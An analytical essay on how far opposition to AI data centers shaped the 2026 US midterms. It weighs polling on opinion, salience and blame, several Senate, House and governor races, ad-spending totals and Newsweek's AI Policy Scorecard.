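Surveys come much closer to a random sample of the country than the places that voted on data centers do. Pollsters can also ask people what influenced their vote, though people can't always answer accurately.

Commentators on the 2026 election often confused three things that surveys measure: whether voters oppose data centers (opinion), how much the issue matters to them when they choose a candidate (salience), and whether they hold one party responsible (blame). The evidence is very strong on opinion but much weaker on salience and blame.

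### Opposition to a data center nearby

Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data center in their own community, Newsweek reported. In August the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults and found that 65% opposed one in theirs, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. About one in nine were in favor. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), written by the four researchers who ran the survey, describes it.

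The gap between 70% and 65% could come from sampling error or wording, so it doesn't show that opposition fell over the summer. The Republican figure of 52% is less certain than the others. A sample of 1,000 probably includes about 300 Republicans, which gives a margin of error of roughly six points, so the true share might be below half. But in November's exit polls, most self-identified Republicans opposed a new data center in their area, as did big majorities of all voters in every Senate battleground, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

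These questions were about data centers near respondents' homes. Many people who would oppose one in their own town might accept one in the next county, as they might a landfill or a prison. The 65% therefore doesn't measure support for a national moratorium, let alone opinions about AI.

The Massachusetts researchers also asked people to explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental harm came up in 28% of the answers, including one about a data center draining the region's water. Quality of life came up in another 15%. One of those answers listed noise, "energy issues" and the look of the site, so the categories overlap. "Energy issues" could mean a higher bill or a strained grid. An AP-NORC poll described in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) found that concern about AI's effect on the environment had grown over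 the previous year.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) calls electricity prices voters' primary concern about data centers. That may be right, but some voters objected for other reasons, and a candidate who promised only to protect people from higher bills would not have addressed their concerns.

### From an opinion to a vote

Large majorities of both parties' voters have for years supported background checks for gun buyers, but few change parties over the issue. Opposition to data centers could work the same way. Suppose a district has 1,000 voters who normally split evenly between the parties, and 52% of its 500 Republican voters, or 260 people, oppose data centers. Democratic voters who oppose data centers can't add to the Democratic total, because they were already voting for the party.

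| Invented case | Republican voters opposed | Issue decides their vote | Of those, blame Republicans | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cares enough to change their vote | 260 | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| One in ten cares enough, but sees no difference between the parties | 260 | 26 | 0 | 0 points |
| One in ten cares enough, and half of those blame Republicans | 260 | 26 | 13 | 2.6 points |
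| One in ten cares enough, and all of those blame Republicans | 260 | 26 | 26 | 5.2 points |

A poll about opposition to data centers would give the same result in all four cases. In the second case, 26 people care a lot but no one changes their vote, perhaps because both candidates have promised a pause or because the town council approved the project.

Republicans needed a shift of about 5.5 points in the closest states to keep the Senate, slightly more than the shift in the last row. So data centers could have lost them the Senate if a little over a tenth of their voters who opposed data centers had switched parties over the issue. That share is conceivable, but those voters would have had to switch because of data centers in particular, in a year when they had many other reasons to.

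The example leaves out angry Republicans who may stay home instead of switching, which moves the margin only half as far. It also leaves out voters who may have moved toward the Republicans because they wanted the construction jobs.

### How much the issue mattered

Pollsters asked which issues mattered to voters in very different ways. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff about what would matter to voters. In July, Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults and let them answer in their own words. NBC News ran a poll in October and reported exit polls in November, and Reason gives the data center results from both. Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026) reports that economic issues were the top concern in NBC's exit polls.

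| Survey | Question | AI or data centers | Economy and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punchbowl News, April | Which three issues will matter most to voters? (asked of staff) | 6% | Cost of living 93%, economy 74% |
| Pew Research Center, July | Which one issue should local candidates for Congress talk about? (registered voters) | Under 4% | 29%, including 15% for cost of living |
| NBC News, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% | Cost of living was the most common answer |
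| NBC News exit polls, November | How big a factor were data centers in your vote? | Over half said crucial or major | Top concern |

People used the figures in the last two rows to support opposite conclusions. Before the election, people who thought the press had exaggerated the issue circulated the 3% figure. The day after, Reason cited the exit polls as evidence that this had been a data center election.

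Both results can be right. The October question allowed only one answer, so a person furious about a nearby data center would still have said "cost of living" if rent worried them more. The October figure is therefore too low as a measure of how many people cared about data centers. The exit polls let people call many issues a major factor without ranking them, so the exit poll figure is too high as a measure of how many votes depended on data centers.

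The July answers can mislead because each voter could give only one. Only 4% of registered voters most wanted to hear candidates talk about Trump, and only 4% named foreign policy, even during a war. But in November, about four in ten voters said they had voted to express opposition to Trump, and just under two in ten to express support, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That poll, the successor to AP VoteCast, covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. Since Trump mattered to most voters in November despite his 4% in July, the 3% for data centers doesn't prove that they were trivial to voters.

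CBS News also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but this is probably not independent confirmation, since CBS and NBC have long shared an exit poll. CBS added that data centers were not the most important issue. An October AP-NORC poll gives a rough idea of where they ranked, because it let registered voters name several top issues. *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (Peoples and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten named the economy or the cost of living, and about two-thirds named health care and the war in Iran. Data centers would rank somewhat below all of these, though the two surveys are only loosely comparable.

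The staff survey is the least useful of the four. Only 5% of staffers expected voting rights or protecting democracy to be among voters' main issues, but in November most voters named either the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue.

In the Massachusetts survey, Republicans would make up about four in ten of the partisans who opposed data centers if the parties were equally large. If Republicans were also four in ten of the 3% who put data centers first, and all of them switched to voting Democratic, the Democratic margin would grow by 2.4 points. That would be enough to flip the Mississippi Senate seat but none of the other eight. The true effect could be larger if many people who said "cost of living" were thinking of their power bills, but it could also be smaller, because it's unlikely that all of those Republicans switched.

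### Which party voters blamed

The most direct evidence on blame comes from a poll that the advocacy group Climate Power published in part on November 23. Hart Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed voters in battleground districts after the election. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers by election day, while neither party had led in August, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). By 56% to 20%, voters said that Trump and Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people.

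Climate Power campaigns for data centers to run on clean energy and chose which findings to publish. The 56% is also less impressive than it looks, because it's easy for voters to agree with an unflattering statement about politicians they have just voted against. Knox reported that voters in NBC's exit polls preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration, not just data centers. Part of the 21 points must therefore be a general preference for Democrats.

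Republicans were already unpopular in August, so their unpopularity is less likely to explain the change since then. Something in the last three months of the campaign, most likely the advertising, seems to have led voters to associate data centers with one party. But those voters may already have been Democrats. Loyal voters tend to adopt their party's position once they hear it often enough, which would widen the Democratic lead on the issue without changing any votes.

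In the same survey, voters blamed data centers most for making energy prices worse, ahead of oil and gas companies and Trump. This supports the argument that data centers mattered, because it connects them to the issue voters cared about most. But a voter who blames the industry more than the president doesn't necessarily vote against his party.

CBS News concluded that opposition to data centers helped Democratic candidates, because most opponents voted Democratic. In Ohio, people who opposed data centers in their community voted for Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News (2026). But opponents would have voted this way even if nobody had considered data centers when voting. Suppose that 76% of people who voted for a Democratic House candidate opposed data centers, as did 52% of those who voted for a Republican, the same shares as in the Massachusetts survey. Democrats would then get about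 two-thirds of opponents' votes because they led the House vote by 14 points and a larger share of their voters were opposed.

Most Republican voters opposed a local data center but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Either the issue mattered less to them than other things, or they didn't blame their own party for it.

None of this shows whether people who cared most about AI voted differently, since someone can oppose a data center without caring much about it. A good test would follow people who voted Republican in 2024 through the campaign and compare those who came to see data centers as crucial with otherwise similar people who didn't. An exit poll interviews each voter only once, after they have decided how to vote. Some people probably decide to vote for a Democrat first and look for reasons afterward, and data centers were an easy reason to find in 2026.

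### Republican ties to an unpopular industry

Jesse Usher Barrett, Jesse Rhodes, Tatishe Nteta and Tim Komatsu, who conducted the Massachusetts survey, argue that Republicans' connections with the AI industry "may have contributed to their poor showing at the polls." They point out that opposition to data centers crosses party lines and that nearly all the ballot measures to limit them passed. If the public dislikes an industry and associates it with one party, that party should lose votes.

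Their survey supports the part of this argument about dislike, but it provides little evidence on whether voters associated the industry with Republicans. It also dates from August, when Hart Research found no partisan advantage on the issue. If voters did come to blame Republicans, they mostly did so after the survey.

Trump was perhaps the only national politician to speak well of data centers, as Reason put it, and the Republican campaign centered its message on him. His super PAC, MAGA Inc., spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ads promoting him and his agenda, Newsweek reported. A voter who knew nothing about a Republican candidate would therefore probably have assumed that the candidate agreed with Trump about data centers, even if the candidate wanted a pause on construction.

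There is also some evidence against the argument. Operatives from both parties told the *New York Post* just before the election that messages against data centers were doing badly with voters. Democrats who led with data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis that *Reason* cites. It attributes this to Republicans also turning against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. Or Democrats may have used the issue most where they were already likely to struggle. The comparison can't show that the ads lost votes, but it doesn't support the idea that they won many.

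### Prices, the war and Trump

Most accounts can explain the result without treating AI as a cause. *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) describes it as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. Survey evidence on which issues mattered to voters and where they placed blame supports this explanation more strongly than one based on data centers.

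High prices should have to meet the same test, since voters in both parties complain about them. Prices clearly mattered to voters. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about eight in ten registered voters, including large majorities of both parties, wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living one of its highest priorities. Voters in NBC's exit polls heavily preferred Democrats on economic issues, which is evidence of blame too. PBS News reported that about seven in ten Hispanic voters, a group that had moved toward Trump in 2024, said in November that Trump's policies had made economic conditions worse.

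Voters have the clearest reason to blame Trump for the war, because he started it. In a spring poll by the *Washington Post*, ABC News and Ipsos, 66% of Americans disapproved of his handling of Iran and 33% approved, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). His approval on the economy had also fallen since the war began in late February. Sanders and Catalini reported that by October, about seven in ten registered voters wanted ending the war to be a top focus for Congress. War in the Persian Gulf also tends to raise fuel prices, so the war and the cost of living partly overlap as explanations.

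Trump's unpopularity overlaps with other explanations for the vote. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters as exhausted and exasperated by him. Some were exasperated because of prices, some because of the war, and a few quite possibly because he had told them that towns without data centers would end up poor. The four in ten who voted to oppose Trump therefore can't be compared with the number who cared about data centers as if the two groups were separate.

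The mood had worsened among Republicans too. The share who thought the country was on the right track fell from 73% in February to 59% in October, according to online surveys by The Harris Poll and HarrisX (2026). Republicans were also less eager to vote than Democrats. In an October AP-NORC poll, roughly six in ten Republicans said voting in the midterms was extremely important, compared with about three-quarters of Democratic voters. A gap like that can lose a party many seats even if no voters change parties.

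Voters under 30 split about evenly between Trump and Harris in 2024, but about seven in ten voted for a Democratic House candidate in 2026. They made up only about a tenth of the electorate, so this shift added only around four points to the national Democratic margin, and most of the swing must have come from people over 30.

The AP Voter Poll found that the Democratic Party was not much more popular than the Republican Party, although Democrats led, sometimes only narrowly, on several big issues, including corruption and the economy. The election result looks more like a vote against those in power than a vote for Democratic policies, including those on data centers.

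Concern about corruption may connect these explanations. In July, 9% of registered voters named government ethics and reform as the subject they most wanted to hear candidates talk about, second only to the economy. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant whose work includes AI issues, told Newsweek that the election had been about "costs and corruption." Huynh thought data centers stood for both, because their builders got tax breaks while voters paid more for power. On this view, data centers gave people a local example of what they already disliked and didn't compete with prices as a reason to vote against Republicans.

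That is plausible, and it would explain why so many people called data centers a major factor but so few ranked them first. But not every complaint about prices was about AI. Electricity is only about 2 or 3% of a typical household's spending, and people who said they were worried about the cost of living also had to pay for groceries, rent, health care and gasoline.

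## Races in which data centers were a campaign issue

A single race can show what the candidates promised, whether their attacks were accurate and how few votes would have changed the result, but not how people would have voted if nobody had brought up data centers. Reporters also chose the best-known examples after the election, mostly because a Republican had lost unexpectedly. Races in which the candidates argued about data centers and the favorite won got much less attention.

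### South Carolina's Senate race

South Carolina's governor appointed Darline Graham in 2026 to the US Senate seat that her brother, Lindsey Graham, had held since 2003. She had never won a general election for the seat, and she had to win a special Republican primary to reach the November ballot.

In a debate before that primary, Graham said "We have to have data centers" and "I just said I'm for data centers." Her Democratic opponent, the pediatrician Annie Andrews, quoted the remarks on a campaign website, *Data Center Darline* (2026), and also used the nickname in her ads. Newsweek reported that the ads presented Graham as a puppet of Trump who cared more about data centers than about the cost of living.

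Andrews's other claims were weaker. Her campaign said one of Graham's first acts as a senator was to support a bill with nearly $70 billion in tax breaks for data centers, but it didn't name the bill. One article it linked as evidence is about Trump's "big beautiful bill," which became law in July 2025, when Lindsey Graham still held the seat. That law lets many kinds of businesses write off equipment faster, not just data centers. The campaign also pointed out that a pro-AI super PAC had spent more than $1.1 million on the race.

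Its main local example was a $2.8 billion computing center in Spartanburg that NorthMark Strategies and its subsidiary Valara Holdings are building in a former Kohler factory. Residents went to court, arguing that they had been denied a meaningful public review. In August, state regulators decided that the rules for public power plants did not apply to the project. Andrews's campaign offered no evidence that Graham was involved in the project.

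The attack reached voters who were already hearing about data centers from their county councils. Thirteen of the state's 46 counties imposed moratoria between January and the end of September, six of them in September (OToole, 2026, *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail*). By October 27, Andrews was also calling for a moratorium (ABC Columbia, 2026, *U.S. Senate Democratic Nominee Dr. Annie Andrews calls for data center moratorium*).

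Andrews beat Graham by 51.1% to 46.7% in the early count given in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), and the final margin was almost the same. The 4.4-point lead would have disappeared if 2.2% of all voters, or about one in 23 of those who chose Andrews, had voted for Graham instead.

That is a small number for an issue that had led to 13 county moratoria. But South Carolina moved more than 22 points toward the Democrats from the 2024 presidential race, so anything that caused a fifth of that shift was enough to decide the election. Data centers could have caused that much, but so could the Iran war, gasoline prices or voters' dislike of a Senate seat staying in one family. Graham also ran well behind her party's candidate for governor, and her support for data centers is one of several possible reasons.

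### Ohio's Senate race

Jon Husted also entered the Senate by appointment. He was Ohio's lieutenant governor until 2025, when he filled the seat JD Vance gave up to become vice president, according to Talking Points Memo's *The Ohio Republican Begging the Senate to Help Him*. His Democratic opponent, Sherrod Brown, lost Ohio's other Senate seat in 2024.

In an ad about a huge data center under construction in Wood County, Brown said Husted "gave away $2.5 billion to these out of state corporations and billionaires," Newsweek reported. Newsweek did not explain the figure, which is most likely an estimate of the sales tax that Ohio has agreed not to collect on data center equipment. If so, "gave away" is an exaggeration, because the state paid out no cash, a lieutenant governor can't grant an exemption alone, and Ohio lost the money only if the companies would have built there anyway.

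Brown's claims about Husted's record were better supported, since Husted had spent years promoting data centers as lieutenant governor, though many other politicians had promoted them too. *Ohio's U.S. Senate candidates recalibrate their stances on data centers* (Baidya, 2026) reports that data centers had been uncontroversial in Ohio for years and that both candidates changed their positions during the campaign. Husted came to support a pause on tax breaks for new data centers. Ohio's other senator, the Republican Bernie Moreno, went further in September and called for an end to the subsidies (Schladen, 2026, *Bernie Moreno Calls to End Data Center Subsidies*).

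Conservatives also attacked Sherrod Brown over data centers. Curtis (2026), in *Sherrod Brown’s Family Financially Benefits From Data Centers Being Erected in Ohio*, accused him of reversing his position while his family profited from the industry. Anyone with a broad stock fund owns part of Amazon and Google, so the charge of profiting is weak unless the family's holdings were unusual.

Husted's main defense was the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have required state regulators only to consider, within two years, charging large users for new infrastructure. Congress has used this kind of requirement since 1978. Husted and other Republicans argued that the bill would make regulators act, but Talking Points Memo's *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted’s Campaign* calls it "little more than a press release."

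The House passed the bill by 417 to 3, so hardly any House Democrats thought it did harm. Senate Democrats complained that it was meant to help Husted's campaign. The four who voted for it were Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock of Georgia, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. Ossoff was up for reelection in a competitive state and may not have wanted to explain a vote against "ratepayer protection." Democrats blocked the bill, which stopped Husted from telling voters he had fixed the problem, though the bill would probably have done very little to fix it.

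*Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reports that Democrats had spent nearly $28 million on data center ads in Ohio by late October, while Republicans had spent nothing. Brown beat Husted by 5.3 points after losing by just under four in 2024, an improvement of about nine points, compared with a shift of nearly 17 in the national House vote. This doesn't suggest that the message was unusually effective, though Brown had less room to improve than most Democrats because he had run well ahead of the party's presidential ticket in 2024.

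The Ohio governor's race also fits poorly with the data center explanation. OPB reported in August that Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate, had called for a moratorium. He lost by 8.3 points, three points more than Husted did. The two men differed in many other ways, but taking the popular position on data centers was not enough for Ramaswamy to win.

### New Jersey's 2nd District

Jeff Van Drew, the Republican congressman for New Jersey's 2nd District, which covers the southern end of the state, including Atlantic City, won by 17 points in 2024. In 2026 he lost to Zack Mullock, the mayor of Cape May. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026), an article in *The New Republic*, treats this upset as a sign that "noisy, polluting" data centers played a part in the midterms. The article starts from the size of the Democratic landslide, which exceeded the party's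 expectations.

DataONE owns a $17 billion, Microsoft-backed data center in Vineland, which is in the district. Mullock criticized it and called for a federal moratorium while researchers study the effects of data centers on the environment and the grid, according to *Republican Jeff Van Drew concedes NJ congressional seat in surprise victory* (Hayes and Yi, 2026). In September the state fined DataONE a record $1 million for running dozens of generators illegally.

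Van Drew tried to stay out of the dispute over the Vineland data center and was at most a hesitant defender of the project. In March his campaign manager wrote that it had "no federal component" and that Van Drew had played no part in approving it. A month later Gothamist reported that Van Drew had received $19,000 in donations from the owners and other executives connected to the site. According to New Jersey Globe's *Inside the battle over data center development that’s quietly reshaping N.J. politics*, he had also said that data centers need scrutiny and regulation, but that he had received reassurances about Vineland.

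Power bills were a less obvious complaint in Vineland than in most places. DataONE's chief executive told New Jersey Globe that the company had first planned to take 50 megawatts from the grid, but then chose to generate more than 300 megawatts from gas on site. That should have limited the effect on other people's bills, but it also meant that neighbors lived near gas generators.

Bayly Winder, another Democrat seeking the nomination, put the Vineland project at the center of his campaign. He pointed out in his campaign's *Winder Rallies Opposition to Large-Scale AI Data Center in South Jersey* (2025) that it would use nearly twice the city's average power use. Mullock, who talked mostly about affordability and his record of winning elections in conservative Cape May, won the nomination.

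*Democratic blue wave washes away Van Drew in 2nd District* (Salant, 2026) attributes the upset to Trump's unpopularity, the Iran war and prices, especially gasoline, which rose in New Jersey from $2.97 to $4.12 a gallon in a year. It doesn't mention data centers. Mullock also had late help from a super PAC that spent more than $1.5 million and was backed by Governor Mikie Sherrill's political group, the Democratic power broker George Norcross and the Laborers' International union. Norcross said Van Drew had brought it on himself by attacking Sherrill. The Laborers represent construction workers, who get jobs building data centers, so the union probably wasn't punishing Van Drew over Vineland.

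Local causes can explain only a limited part of the swing. Early counts had Mullock ahead by five or six points, a shift of 22 or 23 points since 2024. If the district had only matched the national swing of nearly 17 points, the race would have been roughly tied. The data center, the late ads and Mullock's personal appeal can therefore account for only the remaining five or six points combined. Part of that remainder may be Van Drew losing a personal following, since Trump had carried the district by a smaller margin than Van Drew, a little over 12 points, according to Brodner (2026), in *U.S. Rep. Jeff Van Drew concedes to Democrat Zack Mullock*.

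The Vineland project could have decided the race, but Aronoff's case relies heavily on the result being a surprise. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, also begins with the surprise, granting that prices, the war and the usual midterm pattern all favored Democrats but noting that few people predicted such large wins. A surprising result doesn't show what forecasters missed. National polls underestimated the Democratic lead by more than five points, which was bound to produce upsets in districts without a data center as well.

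Precinct results could provide limited evidence of whether data centers affected the vote. Mullock presumably gained extra votes around Cape May because he is the mayor there. Vineland has a large Hispanic population, a group that had grown unhappy with Trump's economic policies nationally, so a big swing in the city could reflect that discontent, opposition to data centers, or both.

### The Texas governor's race

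Texas has more planned data centers than any other state. Governor Greg Abbott, one of the Republicans who turned against them, endorsed an "audit" of their development while the state studied the effects, according to Brookings. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, beat him by 7.1 points. She was one of five Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms who took governorships from Republicans, according to the Associated Press story *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026).

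The most direct testimony from Texas comes from Clayton Tucker, the first Democrat to win the office of agriculture commissioner since 1986. He told the Associated Press that his pledge to fight data centers had been critical to his victory, and that ranchers everywhere had told him they feared for their water. Tucker probably knows what people said to him, but a Democrat could win statewide in Texas in 2026 without that pledge, and winners tend to credit the things they campaigned on. Comparing his margin with those of Democrats who said less about data centers would be a better test of whether the pledge mattered.

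Abbott did five points better than Ken Paxton, the Republican who lost the Senate race the same day. If data centers had been the main reason Texans turned against Republicans, Abbott, as governor, should have lost at least as much support as Paxton, because states have far more say over these projects than Congress does. But Paxton had other problems, including his impeachment by the Texas House in 2023.

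Texas also saw little data center advertising for its size. Otterbein and Thompson put the total at just over $11 million, or roughly 60 cents per registered voter, compared with more than $3 in Ohio. The Texas governor's race still moved 21 points from the state's 2024 presidential result, about as far as Ohio's (19 points).

### How much campaigns spent on data center ads

Most published totals for ad spending come from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political commercials and estimates their cost, but the totals range from $7.6 million to more than $380 million. The $7.6 million figure is from MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026), which reported about 15,000 TV airings by early September.

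| Reported by | Period | What it counts | Total | Democratic side | Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaPost | To early September | TV airings related to data centers | $7.6 million | Not given | Not given |
| MPR News | January to August | Ads mentioning data centers in races for governor, House and Senate | Over $45 million | Over $21 million | Over $22 million |
| Otterbein and Thompson | General election, to late October | Ads about data centers | $173 million | $140 million | $28 million |
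| ABC News | Published November 6 | TV ads mentioning data centers | Over $380 million | More than three times the Republican amount | Not given |

Newsweek's figure of $140 million for Democratic-aligned spending matches the one in Otterbein and Thompson. That figure leaves out Republican spending, the primaries and the last days before the vote. The Associated Press's figure of $380 million covers both parties and any TV ad that mentioned data centers, apparently over the whole campaign.

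Newsweek's $140 million leaves out Republicans, but that explains less than half of the gap between it and the $380 million total. If Democrats outspent Republicans by three to one, their share of the total was about $285 million, still twice Newsweek's figure. Primaries can't explain much of the rest, because spending in the main races was only about $45 million through August. The remainder probably comes from the final days and from a looser definition, which counts the full cost of any ad that mentions data centers, even one with 25 seconds on gasoline prices and five on data centers. The $380 million is therefore a poor measure of what campaigns spent to make data centers an issue, and the $140 million is closer for the Democratic side.

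Through August, the two parties had spent nearly the same amount, and both were attacking data centers. By late October, Democrats had outspent Republicans five to one in the general election. Over the same months, Democrats gained their lead on the issue in the Hart Research poll.

More than half of the $173 million went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. Texas ranked fifth with about $11 million, so South Carolina, which produced the campaign's most famous slogan, must have had less. One state legislative race in the Philadelphia suburbs drew over $4 million, split about evenly between the parties. Many smaller campaigns advertised only online. *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centers by September.

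AdImpact found no commercial that openly promoted data centers. A Republican operative complained in Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) that the companies' communications teams "don't know how to fight." Voters in the heavily contested states therefore repeatedly heard only one side of the argument in ads from both parties.

### Critics who lost and supporters who won

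The clearest defeat for a critic of data centers was in Wisconsin. Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who wanted a moratorium, led in the polls before the August primary for governor. She lost by less than a point to David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, who opposed a moratorium at the time. The Intercept (2026) described the result as a loss for the movement against data centers.

Crowley's Republican opponent then attacked him for being too soft on data centers. Crowley changed his mind and backed a moratorium and an end to the state's sales tax exemption. Although the movement's candidate had lost, Crowley adopted much of its program. He won in November, perhaps because he and his opponent no longer differed on data centers.

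Something similar happened in Pennsylvania, where Governor Josh Shapiro had described the state as "all in on AI" in 2025. According to Brookings, his executive order came after his Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, accused him of favoring technology firms. Brookings also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026, which found that comments about data centers went from mostly positive to strongly negative in both parties, and that Republicans' comments were more negative than Democrats'. Democrats' large lead in ad spending therefore doesn't mean Republican candidates were defending data centers.

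Supporters of data centers who won are much harder to find. Of the 34 winning candidates for governor whose races the Associated Press had called by November 6, 32 favored stronger regulation or restrictions, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to the industry. But this doesn't prove that supporting data centers makes candidates lose, because many losing candidates had also turned against data centers. A fair test would need many candidates who openly defended them in competitive races, and by the fall of 2026 very few were willing to do so.

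## Comparing defeated and surviving incumbents

Comparing members of Congress who sought reelection covers more races than studying a handful of campaigns, because even members who avoided AI before the election have records on it. The day after the vote, Newsweek reported that the lawmakers most enthusiastic about AI had been the most likely to lose. Its figures don't establish this, though it may be true.

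### The AI Policy Scorecard

Newsweek launched its AI Policy Scorecard in September 2026. Each member has separate scores, from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), for data centers and four other subjects, including national security. The scores cover 537 members and draw on votes, bill sponsorships and public statements, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary. Newsweek finished the scores before the election, so the results can't have influenced them.

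Newsweek classes the Republican average of 3.64 on data centers as "Lean Booster". Both parties scored high on national security, with averages of 4.4 for Republicans and 3.9 for Democrats, mainly because both want to compete with China. Newsweek's article on the results calls the losers "AI boosters" without tying the label to one category. A member could therefore have received it partly for being tough on China, which has little to do with local data centers.

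Fifteen House Republicans had lost by the morning of November 4, and Newsweek counted 13 of them (87%) as boosters. *All the Republican House members ousted from Congress* (Nitzberg, 2026) put the number of defeats at 30 or more on November 9, before Virginia Foxx lost. Newsweek's count therefore covers less than half of the House Republicans who lost, of whom there were at least 31. The 13 boosters Newsweek named do not include Foxx or Richard Hudson, who led the Republicans' House campaign committee and whose defeat features in ABC News' *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn't expect* (2026).

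Newsweek doesn't appear to have updated its figure. Including the 16 later losers would put the share between 42%, if none of them were boosters, and 94%, if all were.

Democrats also flipped open seats, where a retiring member's record on AI is less likely to explain the loss. CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026) reports that they flipped more than 40 seats in all, including some once considered deep red.

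### The share of boosters among survivors

Even a complete count of the losers would mean little without the same count for the surviving Republicans. *119th Congress (2025-2027)*, a tally by the US election-tracking site The Green Papers, lists 165 House Republicans whose party renominated them. The true number who ran again is probably a little higher, since 218 Republicans held seats and only 41 of them retired, sought another office or lost a primary. Of the 165 listed, 31 lost and 134 survived. The table uses those totals, but its split between boosters and others is invented.

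| Invented case | Lost | Survived | Share who lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: boosters | 27 | 117 | 19% |
| A: other Republicans | 4 | 17 | 19% |
| B: boosters | 27 | 67 | 29% |
| B: other Republicans | 4 | 67 | 6% |

Boosters make up 87% of the losers in both cases. In case A, they also make up 87% of the survivors, so boosters were no more likely to lose than other incumbents. In case B, they make up only half of the survivors, and boosters were about five times as likely to lose as other incumbents.

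No published count shows which case is closer to the truth. Newsweek gave an average score for Republicans but not the share who were boosters, either among all House Republicans or among those in competitive seats. If a booster is anyone who scored above 3 on data centers, the average of 3.64 means that at least 32% of congressional Republicans were boosters. The share would be that low only if every booster scored 5 and everyone else scored exactly 3. Real scores are rarely that extreme, so the share was probably well over half.

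A separate attempt to classify Congress also suggests a high share. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted members, including 118 Republicans, by their public statements and found strikingly partisan results. It counted Senator Mike Lee of Utah as positive, for instance, because he wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure. The reporter admitted that the method was subjective, and the count left out more than half of the Republicans in Congress.

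If 70% of House Republicans were boosters and their views on AI had no effect on who lost, 13 or more of 15 losers would still be boosters about one time in eight. At 80%, this would happen about two times in five. Newsweek's result would be surprising only if boosters were a much smaller part of the party than its own average suggests.

Republicans also scored higher on data centers, and they lost because of a national swing against their party. Across Congress, boosters would therefore have lost more often than skeptics even if data centers had not changed a single vote. Comparing Republicans only with other Republicans removes that problem, but the type of seat still matters. Several of the 13, including Gabe Evans of Colorado and Thomas Kean Jr. of New Jersey, held districts that both parties had fought over in 2024. They were in danger whatever they thought about AI, whereas a Republican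 in a safe seat could praise data centers and still win.

A better test would compare boosters with skeptics by margin instead of by wins and losses. It would measure how far each Republican incumbent ran ahead of or behind the party's candidate for governor or senator in the same district. That would account for the district's politics and use information from all 165 incumbents. Recent votes wouldn't help much in telling the two groups apart, though, because both voted for the Ratepayer Protection Act, the main data center bill of the campaign.

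Newsweek's Senate figures contain mistakes. It reported that two of five defeated Republican senators had booster scores and called this 60%, but two of five is 40%. The 60% apparently counts Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom Newsweek mentions for the money she received from AI boosters, not for her score. One of the two supposed senators, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open seat. Only four Republican senators had lost by that morning, and Newsweek names only one of them, Jon Husted of Ohio, as a booster. Six senators lost in the end, which is too few for a percentage to mean much.

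### Swings in counties with data centers

Lists of flipped seats that contain data centers have the same weakness as lists of defeated boosters. *What Most Battleground House Districts Have In Common* (Allen and Baustin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 developers were planning or building some 1,500 data centers in 232 of the 435 House districts. Forty of the 69 competitive districts (58%) had at least one, which leaves 192 of the other 366 (52%). Even if data centers hadn't changed any votes, more than half of the seats that flipped would probably have had one planned or under construction.

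Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, matched election returns with data center records in 1,540 counties across 16 states. Fox News reported the results a week after the election in *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Counties with large data centers moved 2.2 points further toward the Democrats than other counties in the same state. The pattern held in 14 of the 16 states and in 25 of the 27 races for governor and senator.

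The group looked separately at "deep-red" counties, which Trump had won by at least 20 points in 2024. Scott (2026) gives further results in *Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box*, but wrongly applies the 2.2-point figure for all counties to the deep-red ones.

| Counties with data centers or proposals | Adjusted for other differences? | Extra shift toward Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| All counties with large data centers | Compared within states only | 2.2 points |
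| Deep-red, large data centers | No | 2.1 points |
| Deep-red, large data centers | Yes | 0.75 points |
| Deep-red, proposed data centers | Yes | 1.1 points |
| Nine deep-red stops on a Humans First bus tour | Yes | 2.2 points |

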